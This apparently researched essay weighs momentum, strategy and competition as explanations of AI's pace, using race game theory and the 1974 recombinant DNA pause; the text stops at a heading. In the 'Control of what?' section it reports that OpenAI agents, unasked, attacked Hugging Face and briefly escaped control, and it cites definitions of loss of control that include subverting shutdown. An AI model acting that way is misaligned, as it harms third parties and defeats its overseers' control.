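# Is AI escaping human control, or going where people steer it? Momentum, competition and choice in AI development

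## Three explanations of why AI advances so fast

Companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models by running a program over enormous quantities of text and other data, on specialised chips, and adjusting billions of its internal numbers until it performs well. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and only a few companies build them. Many now work as agents, pursuing a task over many steps with software tools such as a web browser, often with nobody watching each step. Frontier models improve quickly, and people disagree about what sets the pace. Some say that development runs on its own momentum. Others say that firms, states and investors choose the pace, and still others say that rivalry produces a pace none of them would have chosen.

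In September 2026, people described the same event in two of these ways. On 12 September, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for "pacing", meaning that companies would limit how fast their models gain capability without halting training. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that, left unchecked, this "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind said they agreed that a slower pace was needed.

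Critics argued that the companies could slow down on their own. According to Huang and Isaac, in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*, David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, asked why the companies needed government help to do something they could already do. Senator John Cornyn wrote that developers who wanted to slow down were "free to do so". A columnist wrote in TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* that the companies set their own research schedules and release dates, and that none of those backing the proposal had named a model that would now arrive later.

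Amodei describes a process that is getting ahead of the people who run it, while Sacks says those people are fully able to control it and want something in return for stopping. Cornyn added that the developers' competitors, including the nation's adversaries, would not slow down. This weakens much of his first remark, since a firm can be free to stop and still be unable to slow the overall pace.

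### Three claims that could be false

On the momentum view, AI development now proceeds largely regardless of what any person or institution decides. Its boldest recent defence is *The future of AI is already written*, by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They argue that every invention depends on earlier ones, so the order of discovery is more or less fixed, and that people invent things soon after they become possible, often in several places at once. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, an ocean apart, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil estimate that the computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020; OpenAI trained the model two years later. They add that societies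 with no contact develop similar technologies and institutions, as the Aztecs and the Spanish did with irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials.

The last step in the argument by Barnett and colleagues is that people cannot forgo a technology that offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", and that AI is such a technology. They acknowledge that the United States nearly gave up building nuclear power stations and that nobody clones human beings. They answer that nuclear power had substitutes, while several countries built nuclear weapons, which had none, despite every effort to limit them. Cloning, they add, would take decades to bring benefits and has been feasible for only a generation.

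The evidence is weaker than Barnett and colleagues' confidence suggests. Simultaneous invention shows that no single inventor was necessary, but not that a society couldn't have declined the invention. The list also includes only things that people did invent, so it leaves out any that were refused. The claim that separate societies converged on "the same technologies" can obscure differences in how they used them. Mesoamerican potters put wheels on clay figurines, yet archaeologists have found no carts. The usual explanation is a lack of draught animals, a physical constraint that fits Barnett and colleagues' argument. The chips that made GPT-4 possible existed because customers had paid Nvidia to make them, which might be considered a decision.

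The Mechanize essay concedes, however, that it may be possible to delay a technology or regulate its use. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, so a person could accept nearly everything in the essay and still think his request feasible. The momentum view would be false as a claim about pace if somebody's decision moved the date of an important capability by long enough to matter. The claim that the capability will eventually arrive is harder to test, because its defenders can describe any refusal as a delay that has not ended yet.

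According to the strategy view, the speed and direction of AI reflect deliberate choices by firms, states and investors who could choose otherwise. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, states it plainly: "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable." A scholar of media and politics, he thinks that new technologies develop where there is money to be made, and that regulation does much to determine where that is by rewarding some uses and punishing others. He grants that Amodei's worry is sincere, but notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. The strategy view would fail if decision-makers with the power and the wish to slow development tried to, with consequences they could bear, and development went on just as before. It would also be weaker if governments changed the incentives and the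 pace stayed the same.

On the competition view, each actor chooses freely, but rivalry puts anyone who slows down alone at a disadvantage, so the result may be one that none of them wants. Amodei is the most prominent person to hold this view. He writes of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", and Anthropic can take only one of the three steps in his plan by itself; the others need rival companies and foreign governments. *AI’s safety reckoning* (2026), an editorial in the Indian newspaper Financial Express, compares the situation to an arms race in which everyone may see the danger and nobody wants to slow down first. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* offers the precedent of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max airliner under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Rivalry explains the temptation, but people at Boeing still chose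 to hide the limitations. This difficulty recurs with the competition view, because it is easy to move from "they would have lost out" to "they had no choice". The view would be false if a leading developer slowed down alone and lost little by it.

Karpf, too, describes the industry as in an outright race. He differs from Amodei mainly in seeing the race as another choice, because governments have allowed it and could end it. People who hold the strategy and competition views see the same rivalry, and much of their disagreement is about who could change its terms.

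### Control of what?

The phrase "losing control of AI" combines three abilities that different people hold. Control of systems is people's ability to direct, correct and stop a running AI system. Control of pace is the ability of one developer, or of developers together, to slow or stop building more capable systems. Public control is the ability of governments and citizens to decide what developers may build and release. Any one of these can be lost without losing the others.

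In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily lost control of a swarm of its agents. Without being asked to, they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. But The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that OpenAI then paused training of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little over two weeks, so the company still controlled its own pace, at least on the scale of weeks.

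Nuclear weapons are the reverse case. The United States and the Soviet Union kept control of their warheads through the Cold War, but the world's stockpile grew to roughly 70,000 by the mid-1980s, and neither side felt able to stop first. An AI company could also feel unable to stop first, even if its models obeyed every instruction.

Public control is distinct from both. After two crashes in which pilots lost control of the 737 Max, governments were still able to ground the plane around the world in March 2019. A company might also have obedient models and a schedule it can change at will, while citizens have no say in either. Much of Karpf's complaint is about this lack of public control. He doubts that independent inspectors can do their work without the force of government behind them, whatever a company's leaders intend.

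So an agent that gets around its restrictions is poor evidence that nobody can slow the industry down. We also can't infer from a company's control over its own release dates whether its agents will stay within the limits it sets.

### How policy documents define loss of control

Official definitions of loss of control nearly all concern AI systems. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, collected definitions from laws, expert statements and research papers and found no agreement among them. The definitions differ most sharply over whether control can be regained. The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large panel of experts, and the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, define loss of control as having no clear path to regaining it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose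 models does not require the loss to be irreversible. Definitions also differ over how capable the machine must be. Some writers reserve the term for superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has the broadest definition. It covers systems that behave contrary to their instructions, operate beyond the scope their designers intended, or subvert a shutdown mechanism. Read literally, the bill would include the attack on Hugging Face and many smaller mishaps. The Singapore definition would exclude the attack because OpenAI regained control.

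Stix and colleagues propose grading events by severity (how many people they harm, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A "deviation" causes some harm, but less economic damage than United States agencies associate with a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage but can be contained, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. The July attack looks like a deviation by this measure, since Amodei himself says that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He fears a more capable swarm with the same disposition. The grading helps against false alarms, which worry Stix and colleagues, but they leave out the gradual loss of human influence because they consider it too uncertain to place on the scale. None of these definitions would cover a company that wanted to slow down and found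 that it couldn't.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires the capacity to choose and revise goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough power to deal with disturbances, and subordinates or subsystems whose goals fit one's own. Control in this sense always belongs to someone and applies at some level. A laboratory may have it when the public doesn't, and people can lose control of a detail while keeping control of the larger aim. The definition can therefore cover the pace of AI development and public control, which the policy documents leave out, but it is less precise. Chin and colleagues accept that the potential for loss of control, as they define it, has existed for a long time, and a regulator could hardly use so broad a definition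 to decide when to sound an alarm.

### Older theories of technology

The debate is older than AI. Technological determinism is the doctrine that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave its most thorough modern version in *The Technological Society* (1954, in English 1964). He wrote about "technique", by which he meant every method that people adopt for its efficiency, including advertising and administration as well as machinery. He called technique self-augmenting because thousands of people each make a small improvement, every improvement creates problems that only more technique can solve, and the whole grows without anyone having decided that it should. It would support Ellul's view if people adopted the more efficient method whenever they could identify one, and if refusals did not last. In a foreword for American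 readers, he wrote that people might still escape this course if enough of them came to see the threat and asserted their freedom.

In his 1967 article "Do Machines Make History?", the American economist Robert Heilbroner made a narrower claim that is easier to check. He argued that if technology follows a fixed sequence, we should find simultaneous discoveries, few inventions far ahead of their time, and a future course that informed people can roughly predict. Almost sixty years later, Barnett and colleagues base much of their case on the same kind of evidence. But Heilbroner, unlike them, limited determinism to a particular historical period, in which markets have unleashed technical change and the institutions that might guide it are still rudimentary. He saw this as a problem that would shrink as those institutions grew stronger.

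Langdon Winner, a political theorist, asked in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) why people keep feeling that technology is out of control when they plainly make it themselves. Part of his answer was drift, in which people adopt many technologies, each for its own narrow reason, and the combined effects go beyond what anyone foresaw or intended. He also described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. Today, a firm might buy AI agents to do its work and end up defining its work as whatever the agents can do. Evidence that goals changed after the tool arrived would support Winner. His account fits none of the three views exactly, because people do make choices in it, but without looking far ahead, and they later treat the results as given.

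The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued against determinism in a 1984 article, "The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts", using the bicycle as their case. Athletic young men saw the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s as fast and daring, while many women and older riders saw it as dangerous. The air-filled tyre began as a way to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists scoffed at it until it won races. The low bicycle with two equal wheels looks like a natural end point only in hindsight. Pinch and Bijker would count it as evidence for their view if different groups wanted different designs, workable alternatives existed, and one design prevailed for more than technical reasons. This fits the strategy view. Winner later objected that the method focuses on the groups who had a voice in the design and tends to miss those who had none. His objection also applies to AI, where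 the people with a voice may be a few executives and their investors.

Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, took a middle position, which he called technological momentum. He argued that a technical system is open to social choice while it is young, but that as money, skills and institutions gather around it, it becomes harder to redirect and begins to shape society in turn. One of his cases was the German chemical company BASF. Its engineers mastered high-pressure chemistry to make ammonia, and after the First World War they had the staff, plant and know-how to go on to methanol and then to petrol from coal. The petrol was too expensive for the market, and in 1933 the firm's successor, IG Farben, accepted a price guarantee from the Nazi government. People made a decision at every stage, but the earlier investments made one option look steadily better than the rest.

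Hughes's term is easy to confuse with the momentum view, which is a much stronger claim. Hughes thought that decisions still matter, though changing course gets harder over time, and that a large enough shock can redirect even a mature system. Changing course in AI is already becoming somewhat harder. According to Financial Express, the five largest operators of data centres together issued about $35 billion of debt a year between 2020 and 2024, $93 billion in 2025, and about $170 billion so far in 2026. The companies have to repay this debt out of future revenue, so they and their lenders have a reason to want the expansion to continue. Electricity networks, though, built up their momentum over decades, so if Hughes is right, changing the course of AI will be harder in ten years than it is in 2026.

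### Inevitability as a sales claim

Some recent criticism sets the history aside and asks why people call AI "inevitable". The blogger jodi7768, in *The inevitability fetish*, separates three claims that AI enthusiasts treat as one: you can't stop it, you should not stop it, and you should build and extend it as fast as you can. Death shows why these claims differ, since nobody can stop it for good, yet hardly anyone concludes that we should hasten it. The Mechanize essay moves from inevitability to desirability, and then to a job advertisement for software engineers. More cautious people also use the word. Huang and Isaac report that executives and staff at the safety-minded companies often explain their work by saying that progress is inevitable and that they are the best people to make it safe.

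In *Technocalvinism*, a guest post for the Cosmos Institute, Drago calls the Mechanize doctrine closer to faith than to law. He argues that people have steered technology before, and he wants them to deliberately develop a different kind of AI system, as they did with renewable energy. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit objects that the theory leaves no room for large groups to become better at acting together. He grants that humanity coordinates badly today but argues that this can change.

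None of this shows that the claim is false, since a company can profit from calling a technology unstoppable and still be right. Drago also has a company of his own. The serious reply to the critics is that the methods are widely known. In January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) called the arrival of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". Amodei thought the recipe so simple that if one company held back, others would build the same thing nearly as fast, and that if the democracies held back, authoritarian states would carry on. He called stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei had described a grave danger and then ruled out doing much about it. Eight months later Amodei was calling for a slowdown. The change is smaller than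 it looks, because the January essay allowed for a "slight moderation", but it is a reason for caution when someone who runs an AI company calls slowing down "untenable".

The reply that the methods are already known is only partly right. Nobody can make researchers forget how to train a model, and a ban on systems that many groups can already build would be widely evaded, as American restrictions on encryption software were in the 1990s. But frontier models also require chips, data centres and billions in borrowed money, which are in few hands. Amodei's own case for keeping advanced chips from China depends on this. It seems that stopping AI for good would be extremely hard, but how hard it would be to slow the most advanced work for a year or two is an open question that particular cases can help to answer.

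### Four questions for any case

To find out which explanation fits an episode, one can ask who decided, what else they could have done, what they would have lost by doing it, and whether anyone in a similar position chose differently. If no identifiable person or body decided, the momentum view becomes more plausible. If someone did decide, an alternative counts only if the people involved could have taken it at the time, given what they knew.

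The best way to tell the strategy view from the competition view is to establish how much a developer would have lost by holding back, but this is also the hardest thing to establish. A developer that would have lost some revenue was in a different position from one that would have lost its customers, staff and investors to a rival within months. Yet both will say that they had no choice, and usually only they have the figures. Comparing them with other developers therefore helps. If one under similar pressure did hold back, the choice was open, and what happened to it afterwards gives a better idea of the likely losses than anyone's forecast.

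## How competition can produce a speed that no firm wants

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take the exchange as a sign that each firm would slow down only if its rivals did. Both men could also have said this while intending to carry on. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can't settle whether they were sincere, but it can show when sincere people would race anyway and what would have to change for them to stop.

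### Two firms and one prize

Suppose two firms can each develop a powerful AI system slowly or fast. The numbers here are illustrative. The system is worth 100 to whichever firm finishes first. If only one firm goes fast, it is certain to finish first, and if both go at the same speed, each has a 50% chance. Going slowly is safe, but if the winner went fast, a disaster happens with probability p. In that case, neither firm gets the 100 and each loses 100.

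If both firms go slow, each can expect half of 100, or 50. If both go fast, each can expect 50 when there is no disaster and loses 100 when there is, so its expected payoff is 50(1 − p) − 100p, or 50 − 150p. The other payoffs follow in the same way.

| What the firm and its rival do | Expected payoff to the firm | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Both go fast | 50 − 150p | 35 | 5 |
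| Firm goes fast, rival slowly | 100 − 200p | 80 | 40 |
| Firm goes slowly, rival fast | −100p | −10 | −30 |

When the chance of disaster is 10%, each firm does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. It gets 80 instead of 50 if the rival is slow, and 35 instead of −10 if the rival is fast. Both therefore go fast and get 35 each, although they would each get 50 if both went slow. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises to go slow don't solve it, because each firm would gain by breaking its own promise even if it fully trusted the other's.

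At 30%, a firm does better to go slowly if its rival goes slowly, since 50 is more than 40, and to go fast if its rival goes fast, since 5 is more than −30. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. It has two Nash equilibria, which are outcomes where neither firm would gain by changing its speed alone. Both firms go slowly in one and fast in the other, and both prefer the slow one. The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when p rises above 0.25, the point at which 100 − 200p equals 50.

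Even above that point, a firm in this example should go slowly only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than (1 − p)/3p, which is 78% when p is 0.3 and 33% when p is 0.5. The firms may also disagree about the danger. If one puts it at 10% and the other at 30%, the first will go fast whatever its rival does, and the second, knowing this, will go fast too. A firm that warns of disaster may therefore be sincere even if it races. The firms' beliefs about risk determine which game they are in, and if it is an assurance game, their beliefs about each other determine the outcome.

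*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the switch in a more general form. It compares the gain from winning with the loss from disaster, both measured against a world in which nobody builds the system. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes an assurance game once the risk passes 10%. If disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The post replies to the writer Hunter Ash, who thought the risk would have to be "well north of 50%" before restraint made sense. It argues that an agreement in an assurance game does not strictly need punishments, and that the hard part is checking that the other side has really stopped. But the thresholds depend heavily on whose gains one counts. One commenter pointed out that for an individual leader, building such a system soon might mean living more or less indefinitely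 instead of dying of old age, which makes the gain from winning much larger.

The same disagreement exists about states. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats a race between them as a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game, while *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma. That derivation assumes that each side's security equals its own capability minus some multiple of its opponent's. The formula has no term for disaster, which helps explain why pausing is never the better choice for either side.

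*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that the distinction matters in practice, because anything that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves an assurance game, and the assurance game is easier to solve. The paper adds that firms can fail to cooperate merely because they misjudge what cooperation would be worth to them.

Firms may also prefer that everyone race, a possibility the competition view tends to overlook. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. The unsafe choice always earns more points in that round but adds to the player's own risk of losing everything at the end. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), the race lasts at least five rounds and after that has a one-in-five chance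 of ending each time. Two players who always choose safe development can expect 59 points each. Two who always choose unsafe development can expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of not losing everything, so both do better by racing until the risk passes about 13%. Below that level, neither is stuck in a race they would rather avoid, and if firms see their own position this way, the strategy view describes them better than the competition view does. In the experiment with human players, falling behind drove people to the unsafe choice. Language models played the game more extremely than people did.

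### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. In it, several teams each try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

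Success is worth 1 to the winning team, and disaster is worth 0 to every team. If one team succeeds, the others each get 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as disaster.

When no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, each of n equal teams wins 1/n of the time. If one team cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win, where e is the hostility between teams. But its risk of disaster also rises by the size of the cut in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, teams choose total safety. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them or they are more hostile, and more precautions when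 μ is larger, because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The chances of disaster below come from their formulas with μ set to 2, which means that skill can count for up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| What teams know | Two teams, full hostility | Five teams, full hostility | Five teams, half hostility |
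|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Surprisingly, information can make the race more dangerous. A team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions, while a team that knows nothing about anyone's capability has no particular rival to fear. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends only on its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams. Adding teams nearly always increases the danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams cut precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

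These results depend on strong assumptions. There is one winner and one prize, each team chooses once, and no team can respond to its rivals or decline to build. A team that cares about its own success is therefore in the race by assumption, so we can't use the model to determine whether the team had to enter.

### What later models change

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports the result on the number of firms. It models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match people across a wide range of mental tasks. When more firms share the same total resources, more goes into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has become a bad bet for them. Dziuda explained why in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms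 to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether it took part or not, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Similarly, in the worked example, a firm with a fast rival gets 5 if it also goes fast and −30 if it stays slow.

The result on information has held up less well. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment and respond to each other, while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm is ahead of safety knowledge. In the model, the firms race when the risk is low. When it is in the middle range, racing and pacing are both stable. When it is high, all-out racing is no longer stable, because the leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

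One of the paper's examples from the middle range shows how small a loss can keep a race going. If a leader slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival never slows, the leader gets a payoff of 0.3396, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing immediately. By the same formulas, two level firms that paced together would each get 0.40, about 16% more than they get by racing. So a firm can truthfully say that it would lose something by slowing down alone, even though the loss may be tiny.

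In this model, pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems. A firm that speeds up in secret builds a lead before its rival can respond, and a longer delay makes this more tempting. To shorten the delay, Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with lasting access to a company. Information was dangerous in the 2013 model because teams could use it only to decide how much risk to take, whereas here firms can also use it to detect cheating. But *Racing to Ruin*, a paper by Fudenberg and Koh from two months earlier, shows that greater openness doesn't always help. In that paper's model, stopping is irreversible and each firm suspects that the other may never stop. At middling levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, because each firm prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop.

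*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons for racing. A laboratory that speeds up improves its odds of commercial leadership, and it bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. In Gan's main scenario, three racing laboratories go from AI that automates programming to AI that beats human experts at everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they set a common pace to maximise their joint profit, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. With two laboratories racing, the figures are about 28 months and 53%. Gan attributes 65% of the difference in risk between racing and a common pace to the contest for leadership, averaging over the order in which the two causes are removed.

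These figures are much less solid than they look. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research. He then adjusted the strength of the contest until the model produced that amount of racing. So he shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but not that the contest does explain it. The benefit of slowing down also depends on safety knowledge growing over time. Without that growth, delay would only prolong the danger, and in Gan's model even laboratories acting together would not slow down.

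The models differ on how rivals respond when one firm slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down too if the firm's commitment is convincing. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the winner's prize relative to what every surviving firm keeps. With his main figures, rivals ignore a small slowdown and only partly match a large one. Neither result should be relied on heavily, because neither is based on observations of real firms.

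### Who sets the payoffs?

The models take the prize, the penalties and the rules as fixed, but real firms don't have to. OpenAI promised in 2018 that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building AGI before it did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. In the 2013 model, keeping such a promise would lower e. Firms could also merge or publish their findings. In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the common pace. He notes that real releases come late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals would read them too.

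Changing the rules may take outside help. David Sacks has asked why the companies need the government for this. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, they need it because each company would break a voluntary agreement if it could. The case for government is weaker if they are in an assurance game, since they then need only a reliable way to check on one another, and they could pay for much of that themselves.

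Investors, customers and governments also help set the payoffs. Suppose the winner in the worked example took 70 of the prize and the loser kept 30, perhaps because customers used both products. A lone fast firm could then expect 70 − 170p, and the game would become an assurance game at a risk of about 12% instead of 25%. Suppose instead that the risk is 10% and a government fines any firm that goes fast. A fine above 30 removes the reason to race against a slow rival, and a fine above 45 makes going slowly the better choice whatever the rival does. Both changes alter the firms' incentives without making the firms less selfish. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that races between companies can arise especially where states give them broad autonomy and ignore the risks. Its evidence comes from role-playing exercises, but it fits Karpf's complaint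 that governments have allowed the race.

A rule's effect depends on its details. Financial Express argues that safety would no longer be a disadvantage if the same rules applied to every developer, but that the rules should set safety conditions without regulating the pace of development. In Gan's model, however, requiring every laboratory to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%, because the laboratories race harder.

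*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may also overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A firm that announces a race because it fears competitors may therefore draw others into competing.

The race may have no finish line, since companies have repeatedly overtaken one another and customers can switch. This weakens the pressure to race but does not remove it. In Gan's model, if one laboratory arrives a year before two others, which arrive together, it has a 55% chance of commercial leadership, compared with a third if all three arrive together. If he halves the importance of arriving early, the period lengthens from 18 months to 29, and the risk falls to 49%. Fudenberg and Koh's model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* has no finish line. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, and the firms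 still race when the risk is low.

### Answering for a choice made under pressure

Aristotle discussed a captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm. Nobody would do this for its own sake, but the captain chooses it at the time, so Aristotle counted such acts as closer to voluntary than forced. We would normally excuse the captain because the alternative was drowning. We would be less forgiving if he had thrown the cargo overboard to save an hour, or had sailed into the storm to beat another ship to port.

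AI companies seem to be in a similar position. A company has a poor excuse for not slowing down if it would lose 1.5% by doing so, and a better one if it would go bankrupt. Sharma and Monalisa, writing in the Indian Express, observe that each company can think itself responsible while the race as a whole is irresponsible. They were discussing Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. He was able to leave, reportedly giving up shares he had not yet fully earned, but one researcher's departure does little to slow a company down.

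A common defence is that the danger will exist whatever one company does. A company that uses this defence should give some evidence that its own work neither adds to the risk nor makes its rivals hurry. The defence holds in the worked example, where one fast firm creates the same probability of disaster as two, but only because the example is simplified to keep the arithmetic short. In Gan's model each laboratory's speed adds to the danger, and in the 2013 model an extra team usually does.

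The payoffs also leave out losses to people outside the firms. If each firm in the example also counted a loss of 1,000 to other people, a lone racer's advantage would disappear once the risk passed about 4%, instead of 25%. A firm's fear of losing its market to competitors doesn't justify ignoring those losses.

Companies also still have some choices while they race. A chief executive who says he would pause if the others did can state his terms publicly, let inspectors see his unreleased systems, and support limits that would bind his own company. These steps have drawbacks, but usually much smaller ones than stopping alone, so he can't easily blame his rivals if he declines to take them.

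## Recombinant DNA in 1974: researchers pause their own experiments

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil claim that people cannot forgo a technology with overwhelming advantages. This claim applies to far more than AI, so it can be tested against older technologies. Critics often cite recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms and now use routinely, for instance to make insulin and vaccines. In 1974, several of the method's inventors asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they all did.

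### From one experiment to a general pause

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was joining DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours, to genes from the bacterium *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, pointed out that *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so bacteria that picked up the new DNA might carry tumour genes into laboratory workers. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg could not say for certain that his staff were safe, and he paused the work.

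The technique soon became much easier. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had used a plasmid, a small piece of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, to put genes for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline into *E. coli*. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the academy turned to Berg. Meanwhile, other laboratories were requesting plasmids, and Time's *Doomsday* reports that some planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. Berg was "really shocked". His decision had not stopped others from planning the experiment, much as the competition view would predict.

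On 26 July 1974, Berg and ten others, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter in *Science* titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists to join them in deferring two types of experiment. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other was linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked colleagues to weigh experiments with other animal DNA carefully, but not to defer them, and proposed an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

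### Asilomar and the rules that followed

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. According to *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), a reconstruction by AI risk researcher Katja Grace for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisers expected to lose a vote on their draft and tried to avoid holding one. When one of them asked for a show of hands anyway, no more than five or six people opposed any part of the draft. Watson, who had changed his mind since signing the letter, was among them.

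Two things seem to have helped. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, suggested experimenting with bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, which showed scientists a way to resume their work. On the last evening, a law professor, Roger Dworkin, told the scientists they could be liable if anybody came to harm. He recalled that they found this "novel, shocking and frightening".

The participants agreed that most work should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated danger. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution, each adding to the one before.

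| Risk | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not ordinarily exchange genes |
| Moderate | Gloves, negative air pressure, weakened bacteria | Copying DNA from warm-blooded animals in bacteria |
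| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria | Making the most virulent human pathogens resistant to more drugs |

Some experiments had to wait longer, including those using toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. In July 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that followed the same pattern. They set three levels of biological containment. At the middle level, researchers had to use bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

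The rules started strict and loosened as knowledge grew, as the organisers had wanted. Twenty years later, most of these experiments were unregulated and high-school pupils were doing some of them. The weakened bacteria were hardier than people had thought. The geneticist George Church and colleagues later found that some could live on the remains of ordinary *E. coli*.

### Who could have broken ranks?

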